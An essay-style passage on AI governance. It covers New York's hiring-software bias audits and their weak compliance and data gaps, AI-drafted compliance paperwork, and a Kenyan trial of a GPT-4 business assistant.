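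Adopters with little technical capacity did better with the British Cyber Essentials scheme because specialists updated its short list of controls for everyone. An AI equivalent would be a shared collection of tests for each language and common use, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard also recommend. One of the thirteen projects assessed for GIZ is a collection of text in Kenyan languages, but it is meant for building AI, not testing it. The lack of shared tests makes AI standards harder to transfer than food or security standards. That gap may be easier to fix than a lack of laboratories, because many firms can copy a good test at almost no cost.

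### New York's hiring-software audits

Rich countries have these problems too. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, has produced limited results. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

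A few months later, 155 student investigators looked for the audits on the websites of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers (4.6 percent) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3 percent) had posted a notice.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard treat the first figure as the share of covered employers that published an audit, but the students could not know which employers the law covered. The law applies only when software plays a dominant part in the decision, for instance when its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer judges for itself whether its software does. Two firms could use identical software and only one would need an audit. A missing audit may mean that a firm has broken the law, uses no such software, or has persuaded itself that its managers make the decisions. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders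 can count the firms that comply but not those that don't.

Employers also had reasons to stay quiet. At first, enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know which software screened them. The law doesn't forbid biased software, but a published audit with bad results could help someone sue the employer under federal law. Most employers rent their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's model or training data, and the law puts no duties on vendors.

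Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, from 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies.

The audits that did exist often revealed little. About 16 percent of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some of these the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, which can't reveal anything about the software. Other reports pooled data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. Almost all the firms that published in both years kept the same auditor, and one auditor that awarded passes had apparently never failed anyone.

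Missing data was even more common. The law's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares each group's success rate with that of the most successful group. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.9, which looks fine. But if another 30 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the software rejected, the rate for women would be 45 out of 130 and the ratio would fall to 0.69.

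Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of the audits were missing some applicants' race or sex. If all of those applicants belonged to the group in question, which is an extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they resembled the other applicants, the share would be 28 percent. Either way, a reader of the audit can't tell whether the software passed.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement by the city when they wrote. That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes an agency with more money, more staff and a new research division, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. If more employers publish audits in the next few years, the threat of penalties will be a more likely reason than new skills, since New York's large employers already had access to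 expertise in 2023.

### Documents and advice written by AI

AI can also write much of the paperwork that makes a firm look compliant. In an afternoon, a chatbot can draft an AI policy, a list of risks, a Statement of Applicability and minutes of a review meeting, and adapt them to a small lender in its own words. The ready-made text in the Delve dispute was conspicuous because hundreds of companies shared the same sentences. An auditor would not have that clue if AI wrote each client's documents separately.

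Invented figures illustrate the effect on incentives. Suppose the lender needs 20 working days to write its documents and 50 days a year to run the reviews, calls and checks they describe. Compliance on paper takes 20 days and real compliance takes 70, or three and a half times as long. If AI cuts the writing to two days, paper compliance takes two days and real compliance takes 52, or 26 times as long. Good documents used to be evidence that somebody had at least spent a few weeks on the subject.

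Honest firms gain too, since the loan manager could spend those 18 days telephoning refused applicants. Software can also standardise the calculations in an audit. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) presents a tool from Eticas that helps employers comply with the New York law, and points out weaknesses in the law's requirements, including its measures and the reliability of the data. Eticas sells both audits and compliance software, so it gains from laws that require either. Automating the calculation saves time, but the result will still be useless if the applicants' scores are random or their sex is missing.

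More hopefully, AI might advise weak adopters that can't afford consultants like those who helped the textile plants near Mumbai. A lender can ask a chatbot what a false alarm is, or how to compare loan refusals between traders and salaried workers, at any hour and for very little money.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested whether such advice helps small businesses in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen group of entrepreneurs access to an AI business assistant based on GPT-4 and compared that group's revenues and profits with those of the other entrepreneurs. According to an earlier version by Otis and colleagues, the experiment lasted five months and included 640 entrepreneurs.

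On average, the AI assistant had no detectable effect. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing poorly before the experiment did nearly 10 percent worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The second estimate is less certain, but the gap between the groups was more than 0.2 standard deviations.

The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which suggestions they chose to follow. A chatbot might tell a struggling shopkeeper to cut prices, advertise more and improve the stock. These suggestions are reasonable in general, but someone still has to recognise that a price cut would wipe out this shop's profit.

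That counts against the know-how view, which predicts that the firms furthest behind gain most. It also suggests a risk with ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves the adopter to choose among reasonable suggestions too. A lender that can't judge which risks are serious may follow the easy suggestions, whether from a standard or a chatbot. Low performers might spend time on controls that bring no benefit and neglect the one that matters.

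The comparison is limited because Otis and colleagues measured financial results, not safety. Whether this month's scores match last month's also has a clear answer, unlike an open question about how to run a business. AI may therefore help weak adopters most with narrow, checkable tasks, like explaining an error report or drafting a letter to the vendor. Newer models give better advice than GPT-4, but if the harm came from choosing badly among reasonable suggestions, better suggestions will remove only part of it.
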